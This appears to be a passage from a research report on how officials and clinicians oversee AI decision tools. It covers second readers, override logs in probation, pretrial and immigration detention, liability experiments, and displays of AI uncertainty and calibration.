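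#### Saving the second reader for risky cases

The large Swedish trial mentioned earlier used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The AI scored every scan from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

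*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, with the same rate of false alarms. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced between screening rounds in the AI group (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000 women). That difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI group did not do materially worse. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

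Most women in the AI group therefore had their scans read by only one radiologist, with no sign of harm. But the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from those marks and how much from reserving second readings for the riskiest scans.

In a Spanish trial led by Elías-Cabot, the AI classified about two-thirds of the scans as low risk, and in the AI arm no radiologist read those scans. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that this approach found 15% more cancers than standard double reading but led to nearly 15% more women being recalled.

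England began a much larger test in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that nearly 700,000 people are expected to take part over three years. According to Zhang, at least one person will still read every scan.

Other offices should be careful about relying on these results. Both readers of a mammogram see the same complete evidence, and a reading takes about a minute. A second caseworker may need two hours with a file, and the office may never learn which caseworker was right. The trials also tested AI systems whose accuracy researchers had already measured, whereas Illingworth could not find such a measurement for the DBS's summary tool.

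### What a second review needs

When the work is on a computer, an office can easily make a second review blind by having the software hide the first decision until the second reviewer has recorded their own. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches does not specify whether the second review must be blind. If the second reviewer has to work from the first one's notes, the office can at least mark which parts a person wrote and which came from the AI.

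Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second does little good if both start from the same AI output. Two screeners who each see "high-risk protocol" may agree because the label persuaded both. The second reviewer should start from the caller's account or the original file, without seeing the AI's score or summary, although that takes longer.

Individual feedback requires cases where someone knows the right answer. Hospitals get many such cases from biopsies. A benefits office would have to create them, for example by having a panel decide a sample of old cases from scratch. Whoever scores the reviewers should have nothing to gain from a high accuracy rate, or the office may repeat the mistake of the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

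Second reviewers also need the power to change an outcome, including when their colleague and the AI agree. Skitka's co-pilots could only speak up, and the Board's attorneys could only write memos. If a disagreement automatically restores the AI's output, the second reviewer can stop a bad override but not a bad output. A third person who hears both sides can stop either, as long as that person does not presume the AI's output is correct.

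Few offices can do all this for every case, so they must choose which ones to review. Suppose the DBS gave a random 5% of its 1,200 monthly referrals to a second caseworker who read the whole file, and 2% of the AI summaries had a serious omission. The second caseworkers would check 60 cases a month and could find about one of the 24 omissions. Over a year, these checks would give the DBS a rough estimate of how often its tool fails, but most omissions would still get through.

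The DBS could catch more by choosing cases that seem risky, as the Swedish trial did. But if it relied on the AI to choose them, a case that the AI wrongly summarised as harmless would probably never reach a second caseworker. The DBS would also need the random sample to find out how often that happened.

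## Whether recording disagreements improves decisions

Second reviewers can check only some of an office's cases, but case software can record every decision in which an official departs from the AI. In principle, managers could learn from these overrides, but the evidence so far is discouraging. US federal probation officers made a risk tool's predictions worse by overriding it, even though their overrides were recorded. In US immigration detention, the agency responded to officers' recorded objections by making its tool harsher, although officers can object often and still be wrong.

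### What a disagreement log holds

A useful log entry includes at least the AI output, the official's decision, the official's reason and what happened later. In a child welfare office, an entry might record that the score was 6, that the screener opened an investigation anyway because the caller had described injuries missing from the county's records, and that the family later received services. To reproduce the score, the office also needs to know which data and software version produced it. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe a similar chain from source data to recommendation, decision, effect and feedback.

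An office can use a log of officials' disagreements with an AI tool to hold officials to account, to find faults in the tool, or to measure whether its oversight works. The office needs names to hold officials to account, but to find faults it needs reasons from many officials, which it can pool. If 30 screeners in one month write that the score ignores a family's earlier referrals, the software has probably lost some records, whoever the screeners were. To measure oversight, the office needs to know how cases turned out, including those where officials agreed with the AI.

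The first use can undermine the others, because officials who expect trouble over a bad override may write whatever reason protects them best or avoid making an entry.

Without data on outcomes, an office can calculate little more than an override rate, which is a poor measure of judgement, for the reasons given in the first section. Suppose two officials each decide 1,000 cases with a tool that is wrong in 100 of them, and each overrides 100 outputs. Both have an override rate of 10%, even if one picks outputs at random and the other usually overrides outputs that are wrong.

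| | Overrides at random | Overrides accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| AI errors corrected | 10 | 80 |
| Right outputs overridden | 90 | 20 |
| AI errors left in place | 90 | 20 |
| Total errors (100 with the AI alone) | 180 | 40 |

If the log includes outcomes, a manager can see that 10% of the first official's overrides were right, compared with 80% of the second's. But half of each official's remaining errors are in the 900 cases where the official agreed with the AI, and a log of disagreements omits those cases.

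### Overrides in federal probation

US federal probation officers use a risk tool to decide how closely to supervise people who are on probation or have left prison. They can override the tool's risk level if they think it misses something about the person. Lowenkamp, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, examined 259,571 people under this system. Nearly all the overrides raised the risk level, moving many people, especially those convicted of sex offences, into the highest supervision categories. The officers' adjusted levels predicted reoffending less well than the tool's original ones.

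This is a poor result for oversight, but it does not prove that each override was a mistake. An officer may supervise someone convicted of a sex offence more closely because a new offence would be serious, even if unlikely. Closer supervision might also prevent some of the crimes the officer feared, which would make a sound override look wrong.

A study of parole in Georgia reports better results when officers overrode a risk tool, but its design is too weak to support that conclusion. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) looked at 8,352 people whose risk scores were close to a boundary between supervision levels. When officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended, people were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years. But the officers chose whom to supervise more strictly, and those people had fewer earlier drug arrests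 on average than people whose officers followed the tool (1.26 against 1.89), so they might have reoffended less anyway. Assamidanov and Powell say parolees were assigned to officers at random, which could have supported a fairer comparison, but their estimates compare the overridden cases directly with the rest.

Even if stricter supervision did reduce arrests, it might have worked just as well for people the officers did not pick. An office that adds outcomes to its log will also struggle to separate good judgement from the effects of the decision, and it will never observe some outcomes.

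### Why pretrial officers override

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Pretrial officers in Virginia interview people in jail after an arrest, fill in a risk tool and send the judge a report. An officer who disagrees with the tool's recommendation can override it but must write a short justification for the court. Under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations.

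Some officers overrode the tool because they cared about a danger it did not measure. One described a homeless person who used heroin daily and had no friends or family. The officer expected this person to be back in jail or dead soon after release. The tool assessed the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, but not the risk of an overdose.

Others were protecting themselves or their agency. One officer recommended against bail for people charged with child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge", even though many of them had no criminal record. Another did the same in rape cases, preferring to leave the decision to release to the judge so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency if the person committed another rape.

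These motives would be hard to tell apart in a log. Officers spoke frankly to a researcher, but few would write "optics" in a statement to a judge. They would more likely cite the seriousness of the charge, which reads like a judgement about risk. A manager looking for faults in the tool could then conclude that it underestimates the risk from defendants facing serious charges, when the officer was actually worried about publicity.

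Some disagreements never became formal overrides. Officers could describe aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report, which let them argue against the recommendation without using up their 15% override allowance. One officer admitted changing the answers on employment and drug history when a defendant was near a cutoff, to see whether the recommendation changed. If the officer kept the new answers, the log would record agreement with the tool.

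The definitions are loose enough that someone could alter the answers after seeing the result. One officer counted 20 hours of work a week as employment, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. A log of every change would at least show if someone had done so.

The 15% limit also makes sense only if the tool is rarely wrong. If it were wrong in 20% of cases, an officer who corrected every error would break the guideline. State officials questioned one officer who often overrode the tool, though they imposed no penalty. Riley's interviews cannot show how common these practices are, but they give reason to doubt that a log of formal overrides records most of the disagreement in an office.

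### Officers' objections and the detention tool

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) kept one of the largest disagreement logs that researchers have studied. For *The Human Factor* (2019), Koulish and Calvo obtained records of 1.4 million detention assessments from 2012 to 2016. The Obama administration introduced the agency's risk tool partly to encourage officers to detain fewer people. Officers and supervisors who disagreed with the tool's recommendation had to enter an explanation on screen.

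Officers objected much more often when the tool rated someone a low security risk than when it rated someone a high one.

| Version of the tool | Officers dissented from low-risk ratings | Officers dissented from high-risk ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use after the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, in use from May 2015 | 20.3% | 1.7% |

The agency went through 19 versions of the tool in these years. In a January 2014 memo, headquarters told field offices that a new version would put more weight on criminal records, so fewer people would receive a low security rating. It said the change was intended to reduce overrides by supervisors. Three years later, the agency stopped the tool from recommending release.

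The agency used its log to find faults in the tool, but it treated every disagreement as a fault. That works only if the officers are usually right. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 100 people, 90 of whom would cause no trouble, and officers pick 30 of the 100 at random and detain them. About 27 of those 30 are detained needlessly. If the agency then adjusts the tool to recommend detaining all 30, the same 27 people remain in detention, but the log no longer contains any sign of a problem. The tool would also appear to have improved if anyone later measured it against officers' decisions.

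Some evidence suggests that the dissents reflected more than the facts of each case. On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Over the surrounding six weeks, officers dissented from 26% of low-risk ratings on average, but the rate reached 43.5% the day after the announcement and 53.1% the next day. The mix of people in custody is unlikely to have changed so quickly. Koulish and Calvo's statistical model gives a smaller effect, estimating that the endorsement widened the gap between dissents from low-risk and high-risk ratings by 4.6 percentage points.

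Koulish and Calvo call the officers' tendency to object more to low-risk ratings a "punitive bias". They adjust for some features of the cases and offices but do not report what the people ICE released did afterward. Some of the objections may therefore have been sound, especially if the administration made the first versions too lenient.

Not every revision followed the officers' wishes, either. One in February 2015 mainly reflected new enforcement priorities and stopped counting minor traffic offences, such as driving without a licence, towards the security rating. The 2014 memo is still direct evidence that an agency can respond to staff objections by changing the tool to match them. To use such objections safely, an agency would first have to check a sample of them against independent evidence.

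### When only disagreement needs a reason

Many logs record officials' reasons for overriding an AI output but not for agreeing with it. The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool recommends cases for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on documents the campaign group obtained from the Home Office, reports that officials must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, and that they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

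Lawyers quoted by Privacy International say that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording reasons. The Home Office, quoted by the data protection regulator (the ICO), says that staff consider each recommendation and have no targets for how many to accept or reject. Without targets, officials have less reason to favour either answer, but rejecting still takes more work. The published documents do not include acceptance rates, so readers cannot tell from them how much the extra work affects decisions.

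The rule also affects who looks responsible for a mistake. Officials who accept a wrong recommendation can say they followed the system, much as a bail recommendation can shield a judge from blame, but officials who reject a sound recommendation have signed their reasons for doing so.

#### Radiologists and AI results kept on file

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether people defer more when the AI result stays on record. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from AI products, but the researchers had made up these results and deliberately made 12 of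 the 90 wrong.

The researchers said the AI results would stay in the patient's file for one session, but that nobody would save the results for another. The analysis covers five radiologists because the sixth did not fully believe the cover story.

| | No AI | AI results not saved | AI results kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI had called normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
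| Ordered a scan after the AI's false alarm | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

The radiologists followed more of the false alarms when the results stayed on file (p = 0.03). The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. Both effects are small. Five readers and eight false alarms make only 40 readings, and 5.5 percentage points is about two of them. The radiologists also deferred heavily when they thought nobody would save the results, so the record can explain only a small part of their errors. The record might matter more in a hospital, where a patient can sue. These radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers.

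#### What mock jurors think of disagreement

Radiologists have some reason to worry about disagreeing with AI on the record. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 adults acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, 56% of participants sided with the patient. This share was 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

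The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable, since an AI finding is some evidence that a careful radiologist could have seen the bleeding. But a juror sees only the one case in which the AI was right, and none of the false alarms that the same radiologist correctly dismissed. Telling jurors the AI's error rates can partly correct for this. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third.

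A record of the radiologist's own first opinion may also help. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who had rejected a correct AI warning. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. According to the medical news site AJMC (2026), nobody yet knows whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the problem.

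Disagreeing with an AI system can count against a doctor even when the treatment is the same. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended a survey experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor chose a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy, with or against an AI system's advice. They rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7. The study included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts usually leave the question of reasonableness to a lay jury.

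| | 1,202 US laypeople | 248 German physicians | 1,358 German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

American laypeople rated a doctor about 0.4 points higher when the AI agreed, whichever dose the doctor chose. German physicians gave clearly higher ratings for agreement only when the doctor chose the non-standard dose, and German laypeople only when the doctor chose the standard one. No group rated a doctor higher for going against the AI. The differences are modest, though, and even the lowest average was above the middle of the scale.

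These participants judged short written cases and did not deliberate as real jurors would. Still, doctors may act on the risk whether or not real juries would behave this way. Grayson Baird, who worked on the Brown experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because the consequences of doing so are too serious.

Officials can also be blamed for agreeing with a tool. Prosecutors in Virginia made pretrial officers feel personally to blame when the tool recommended releasing people, particularly in cases of domestic violence or child sex offences. One agency responded by adding a disclaimer to every report that the software generates the recommendations and that they do not reflect the staff's opinions. Where a release can bring more blame than an override, officials have a reason to reject recommendations to release and accept recommendations to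 detain. An office that wants to know how its log influences officials should therefore examine overrides of release recommendations separately from overrides of detention recommendations.

### Reasons, audits and feedback

Asking officials to also give a reason when they agree with the AI, as suggested earlier, need not take much time. If each reason took a minute, staff at Allegheny County's hotline would spend about 80 minutes a day on them in total. The bigger risk is that officials would paste in the same sentence every time. An office could make that harder by asking for the fact in the file that counts most strongly against the decision, since officials would have to look for it.

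None of the studies above tested whether officials decide more accurately when they must log reasons for every decision than when they must do so only for overrides. Requiring reasons every time would also add paperwork, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) counts "defensive documentation" among the burdens that decades of procedural rules have placed on US agencies.

Auditing a sample of cases where officials agreed with the AI would reveal errors that override logs don't record. In the earlier example, an auditor who decided 100 of these cases afresh for each official would expect to find about 10 errors by the first official and two by the second.

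Random checks at the Board of Veterans' Appeals failed more because the reviewers were lenient and lacked power than because the checks relied on sampling. Caputo proposes that courts defer more to agencies that have tested their AI tools against set standards, which would give agencies a reason to audit properly. No court has yet tried this in the cases described here.

Feedback on outcomes has better experimental support. Cymek found that people working in pairs can keep checking carefully when they expect individual feedback, at least for the length of a laboratory session. This finding does not show that officials learn from the feedback which outputs to reject.

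Feedback can also mislead if it comes from only one kind of case. An officer who hears about every released person who commits a crime, but never about detained people who would have caused no trouble, will have reason to detain more people each year. If the agency then adjusts its tool to match the officer's decisions, the tool will recommend detention more often too. An agency can reduce this risk by including in its feedback past cases that an independent panel has decided from the full file, and by reporting needless detentions to officers as errors.

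## Whether showing uncertainty helps officials tell good advice from bad

Logs and audits reveal errors after officials have decided. Displaying uncertainty could help earlier by showing them which AI outputs are most likely to be wrong. In one recent trial, physicians did better with such a display. In most other experiments, extra information on the screen mainly changed how often people followed advice and did little to help them pick out the bad advice. If a system reports high confidence in wrong outputs, showing that confidence can do more harm than showing nothing.

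### What a confidence figure means

An AI system's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Suppose a tool assesses 100 benefit claims and marks each assessment "80% sure". The tool is calibrated at that level if 80 of the assessments are right, and overconfident if only 60 are.

A confidence figure is useful to officials only if it varies between cases and is accurate at each level. A tool that is right in 80% of cases could show "80% sure" on every one and be perfectly calibrated, but officials would learn nothing about which cases to check.

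Officials can also confuse how high a risk is with how certain the score is. A family new to a county can get a low risk score just because the county has few records on it. Showing the score's uncertainty could help officials distinguish that family from one with a long, reassuring record.

Designers can show uncertainty in several ways.

| Display | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% sure" next to a suggested diagnosis | Misleading if the system is overconfident |
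| Range or set of answers | A risk score between 6 and 15, or three possible diagnoses | May be too wide to act on |
| Highlighted passages | Doubtful words in a summary appear in red | Cannot mark what the summary leaves out |
| Traffic light | Red, orange or green next to a recommendation | Officials may not know what each colour means |
| Declining to answer | "No advice available" | Officials get no help with the hardest cases |

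Confidence percentages are the simplest to add, but people do not always act on them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reports a small test in which five medical experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score on screen. They still agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. Some of those wrong predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. The test had no group without scores, so it cannot show whether the scores helped.

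### A traffic light for physicians

The most encouraging result comes from Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the earlier trial of AI-trained physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to work on six written cases with or without a remedy for automation bias. All the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors planted by the researchers.

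One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Reviewers again graded the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group they were in. The group with the display scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be slight or large. In the earlier trial, planted errors in half the cases lowered scores by 14 points. The display may have offset about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

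#### Where the signal came from

According to the trial's registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in every recommendation. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three gave 100%, and orange otherwise.

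GPT-5.1 also generated the recommendations. A model that rates its own answer may repeat the reasoning that led to a mistake and rate the mistake highly. Models from other companies provide a more independent check. But models that learned from similar material can miss the same mistake, and then all three ratings will be high.

The trial was an easy test of this arrangement because the rating models only had to detect errors that the researchers had added to the recommendations. In a hospital, the light would have to turn red for mistakes that a model makes unprompted. Other models are more likely to make those mistakes too, so the benefit could be smaller.

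A red light is also easy to misread. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, an average rating of 85% would turn the light red, even though the recommendation would probably still be right. Physicians should treat a red light as a reason to check the recommendation, and reject it only if they find something wrong.

#### Two cues in one display

The trial cannot show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light helped, because the physicians in the display group saw both. The accuracy figure was the same for every case, so it could change how much physicians trusted ChatGPT overall, but only the rating and its light could show them which recommendations to doubt.

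General suspicion would have helped in this trial because half the recommendations were wrong. With a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases, the same suspicion could easily do more harm than good. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups: one with neither cue, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both.

The average score also covers all six cases, so it could rise because physicians rejected more wrong recommendations, accepted more right ones, or both. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases would have risen by about 15 points.

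### More information without better judgement

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated these possibilities in a preregistered experiment, with the analysis plan published in advance. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. An AI system that was right 75% of the time assessed each price. Some participants saw only its overall assessment. Others also saw its conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone, or a written explanation, or all of these.

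| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall opinion only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Plus separate opinions on photographs and details | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Plus an explanation | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Plus separate opinions, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

People made better decisions when the screen showed more information, but mostly because they agreed with the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. They also caught fewer of its errors. By a rough calculation, their ability to tell good advice from bad (sensitivity, or d′) rose only slightly, from about 0.3 with the plainest screen to 0.4 with the fullest.

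Across all the groups, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. In every 100 decisions, they corrected about 10 AI errors and added about 21 of their own, so their review fails the net-benefit test. They were right about 64% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI. To match the AI's accuracy, they needed to override wrong advice at least three times as readily as right advice, but they did so only 1.4 times as readily.

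When the two opinions agreed, showing them to participants raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. The AI was no more likely to be right when the opinions agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time either way. Showing participants the opinions changed almost nothing when they disagreed.

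Both opinions about each car came from the same model, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two independent appraisers. Officials could make the same mistake of giving agreement too much weight when they see several green lights in a row.

The participants were ordinary car buyers, and none of the screens showed how likely the advice was to be right. Mishra and colleagues think people needed such a signal. Their results therefore do not contradict the physicians' trial, where the traffic light at least rated each recommendation. But they do show that a gain in accuracy can come entirely from following a good system more often, which is a problem for research in general. Among the studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention helped, five that it did harm and six that it had no clear effect.

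### Warnings and highlighted words

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested two additions that an office could cheaply make to a chatbot. Its 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and could change their answers. Some participants saw a reminder to verify the advice, and others saw uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

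| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |

Highlighting made people more suspicious of the advice overall. They rejected more wrong advice and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. They also seemed to follow less of the right advice, although that drop could be due to chance. The reminder worked better, since people who saw it were more selective about which advice to follow.

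That success may not last in an office. It came from two logic questions, and neither the reminder nor the highlighting made people more selective in the bean-estimation task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people learn to ignore a message that never changes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tried it.

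Another problem with highlighting is that the colours showed how predictable each word was to the model, not how likely the sentence was to be true. The darker red marked words to which the model had given a probability below about 37%. A model might divide the probability between "doctor" and "physician" when both are correct, or give a high probability to a wrong date. Participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the highlighted words.

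In the AI summaries at the Disclosure and Barring Service, such highlights would lead caseworkers to check some statements that were merely awkward to phrase. Neither the highlights nor the citations already in the summaries could show caseworkers that a page was missing.

### Sets of possible answers

A system can also list every answer that it cannot rule out. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the usual method, conformal prediction. Suppose a hospital wants lists that contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time, and has 99 past cases with confirmed diagnoses:

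1. For each past case, it records how much probability the model gave to the true diagnosis.
2. It ranks the cases from the highest of these probabilities to the lowest, and uses the 90th as a cut-off.
3. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off.

Easy cases then produce short lists, and hard cases produce long ones. If new patients resemble the old ones, the lists will contain the right diagnosis at least 90% of the time on average.

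In a preregistered trial, Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned people to work without AI, with lists of three answers, or with lists whose length varied with the model's uncertainty. The tasks included naming objects photographed from odd angles. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but in all three tasks people did better with the lists of varying length. The experiment did not compare these lists with a single AI answer, which is what most officials see now, and the tasks needed no professional knowledge.

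A list of possible answers can include the right one when the model's first choice is wrong. In four cancer classification tasks described in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the list did so in 79.7% of such cases. For one patient with breast cancer, the list showed that the tumour's status for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, was uncertain and needed another laboratory test. But no clinicians used the lists in this analysis, and a doctor who considered only the listed answers would have been wrong in the remaining fifth of the cases where the first choice was wrong.

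Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it is unclear how conformal prediction's guarantee relates to what a decision-maker needs. The guarantee describes an average over many cases, while an official has to decide a single case. Suppose a child welfare tool gives ranges that contain the true risk level for 95% of 900 families with long records, but for only 45% of 100 families new to the county. The ranges are right for 90% of families overall, as guaranteed, but a screener dealing with a family new to the county should not rely on them.

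Staff may like displays of uncertainty whether or not they help. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025), 42 nurses rated calibrated ranges as clear, trustworthy and useful, and uncalibrated ones as unclear. The survey did not test the nurses' decisions.

### When the system gives no answer

A system that declines to answer the cases it is least certain about can spare officials some bad advice. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. If it declines the 100 least certain cases, and would have been wrong in 50 of them, its error rate on the cases it answers falls from 10% to about 5.6%.

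Officials would then have to shift their time from the 900 cases with advice to the 100 without. The official in the first section, who corrects 60% of wrong outputs and overrides 5% of right ones, would correct 30 errors among the 900 but add about 43. Reviewing those cases the same way as before would make decisions worse, even though the same official does some good by reviewing all 1,000.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how an AI's withholding advice on some cases affects whether people accept its advice on others. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. For one group, the AI gave no advice on two of them. The table shows how often people then accepted its advice on the last two decisions.

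| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes gave no advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts became more willing to take advice. Acceptance fell slightly among the others, but this could be due to chance. The experts also found the work less tiring when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 points of the experts' increase in acceptance.

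The experiment does not show that withholding some advice helps people catch errors, because the AI's advice was always sound and the researchers withheld it at random. Accepting more of it was therefore harmless. If some of the advice shown were wrong, professionals who had become more receptive might follow that too, especially if they assumed that the system withheld any uncertain advice.

An office also has to make sure that staff do not misread a missing label. A screener who sees an empty box where a high-risk label would normally appear may conclude that the family is safe. With a message such as "not enough records to calculate a score", the screener would know why the label is missing and what to look for.

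### When the system is confidently wrong

Any display of an AI system's confidence encourages officials to check low-confidence cases more carefully and high-confidence cases less carefully. This saves effort if most errors are in the low-confidence cases, but if they aren't, officials will give too little scrutiny to the cases that most need it.

Suppose a tool marks 800 of 1,000 cases "95% sure" and the other 200 "60% sure". Without seeing these figures, an official corrects 60% of the tool's errors and overrides 5% of its correct outputs. With them, the official checks the "95% sure" cases less carefully, correcting 20% of errors and overriding 1% of correct outputs. The official checks the "60% sure" cases more carefully, correcting 80% of errors and overriding 10% of correct outputs. The next table compares a calibrated tool with one that is right in only 80% of the cases it marks "95%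 sure".

| | Errors with the AI alone | Errors after review, no figures shown | Errors after review, figures shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures are calibrated | 120 | 92 | 68 |
| "95% sure" is right only 80% of the time | 240 | 134 | 162 |

The same display prevents about 24 errors in the first office and causes about 28 in the second. Staff could not tell from the screen which kind of office they work in. A tool can also move from the first row to the second without any change to its software, for example if the county starts receiving families from an area its records do not cover.

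People can learn to discount an overconfident system if they find out quickly when it was wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge whether an AI was right from its stated confidence alone. For one group, the AI overstated its confidence so much that when it stated about 75%, it had an even chance of being right. In the first ten rounds, this group accepted 62% of the wrong answers, compared with 48% in a group whose figures were not inflated. By the last ten of the 50 rounds, the first group's share had fallen to 19%.

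These participants found out the right answer within seconds of every round, whereas child welfare screeners and bail judges often never do. Some patterns are hard to learn even with instant feedback. When Li and Steyvers reversed the figures so that higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of participants still did poorly near the end.

An inflated confidence figure can occasionally improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people made more accurate decisions when the researchers presented an AI as more confident than it was. This is plausible where people reject too much good advice, as they did in the data that Berger and colleagues pooled. But a public office should not inflate these figures, because a false figure in a case file could mislead a supervisor, a judge or the person appealing the decision.

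### Who should check the figures

The institution that uses the tool has to check the tool's calibration, because nobody else is likely to have both its confidence figures and the outcomes. A vendor can test the product on its own data, but those cases may differ from the local ones. A caseworker sees too few outcomes to tell whether the tool is right 95% of the time or 80%. In a hospital, the job could go to a quality or patient-safety team that can match the AI's outputs with biopsy results. In a child welfare agency or a court's pretrial service, it could go to analysts who do not decide cases themselves. Smaller offices that use the same tool could share an analyst, as long as each office still looks at its own results.

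The analyst's basic task is to group past outputs by stated confidence and count how many in each group were right. The sample must include cases where the official agreed with the AI. If 100 outputs marked "95% sure" include 20 errors, the tool is clearly overconfident. A smaller gap is harder to detect. If true accuracy were 90%, a check of 100 such outputs would reveal the overconfidence only about half the time.

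Small samples also make the guarantees attached to sets of answers less dependable. The standard guarantee formally holds for a sample of any size, and *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that this may lead inexperienced clinicians to rely on too few local cases. The guarantee holds only on average over all the samples a hospital might have drawn, and the usual statistical formula shows that its actual sample may give a much worse result.

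| Local cases used to set a 90% target | Where the true figure will fall in about 95% of hospitals |
|---|---|
| 19 | 74% to 99% |
| 99 | 83% to 95% |
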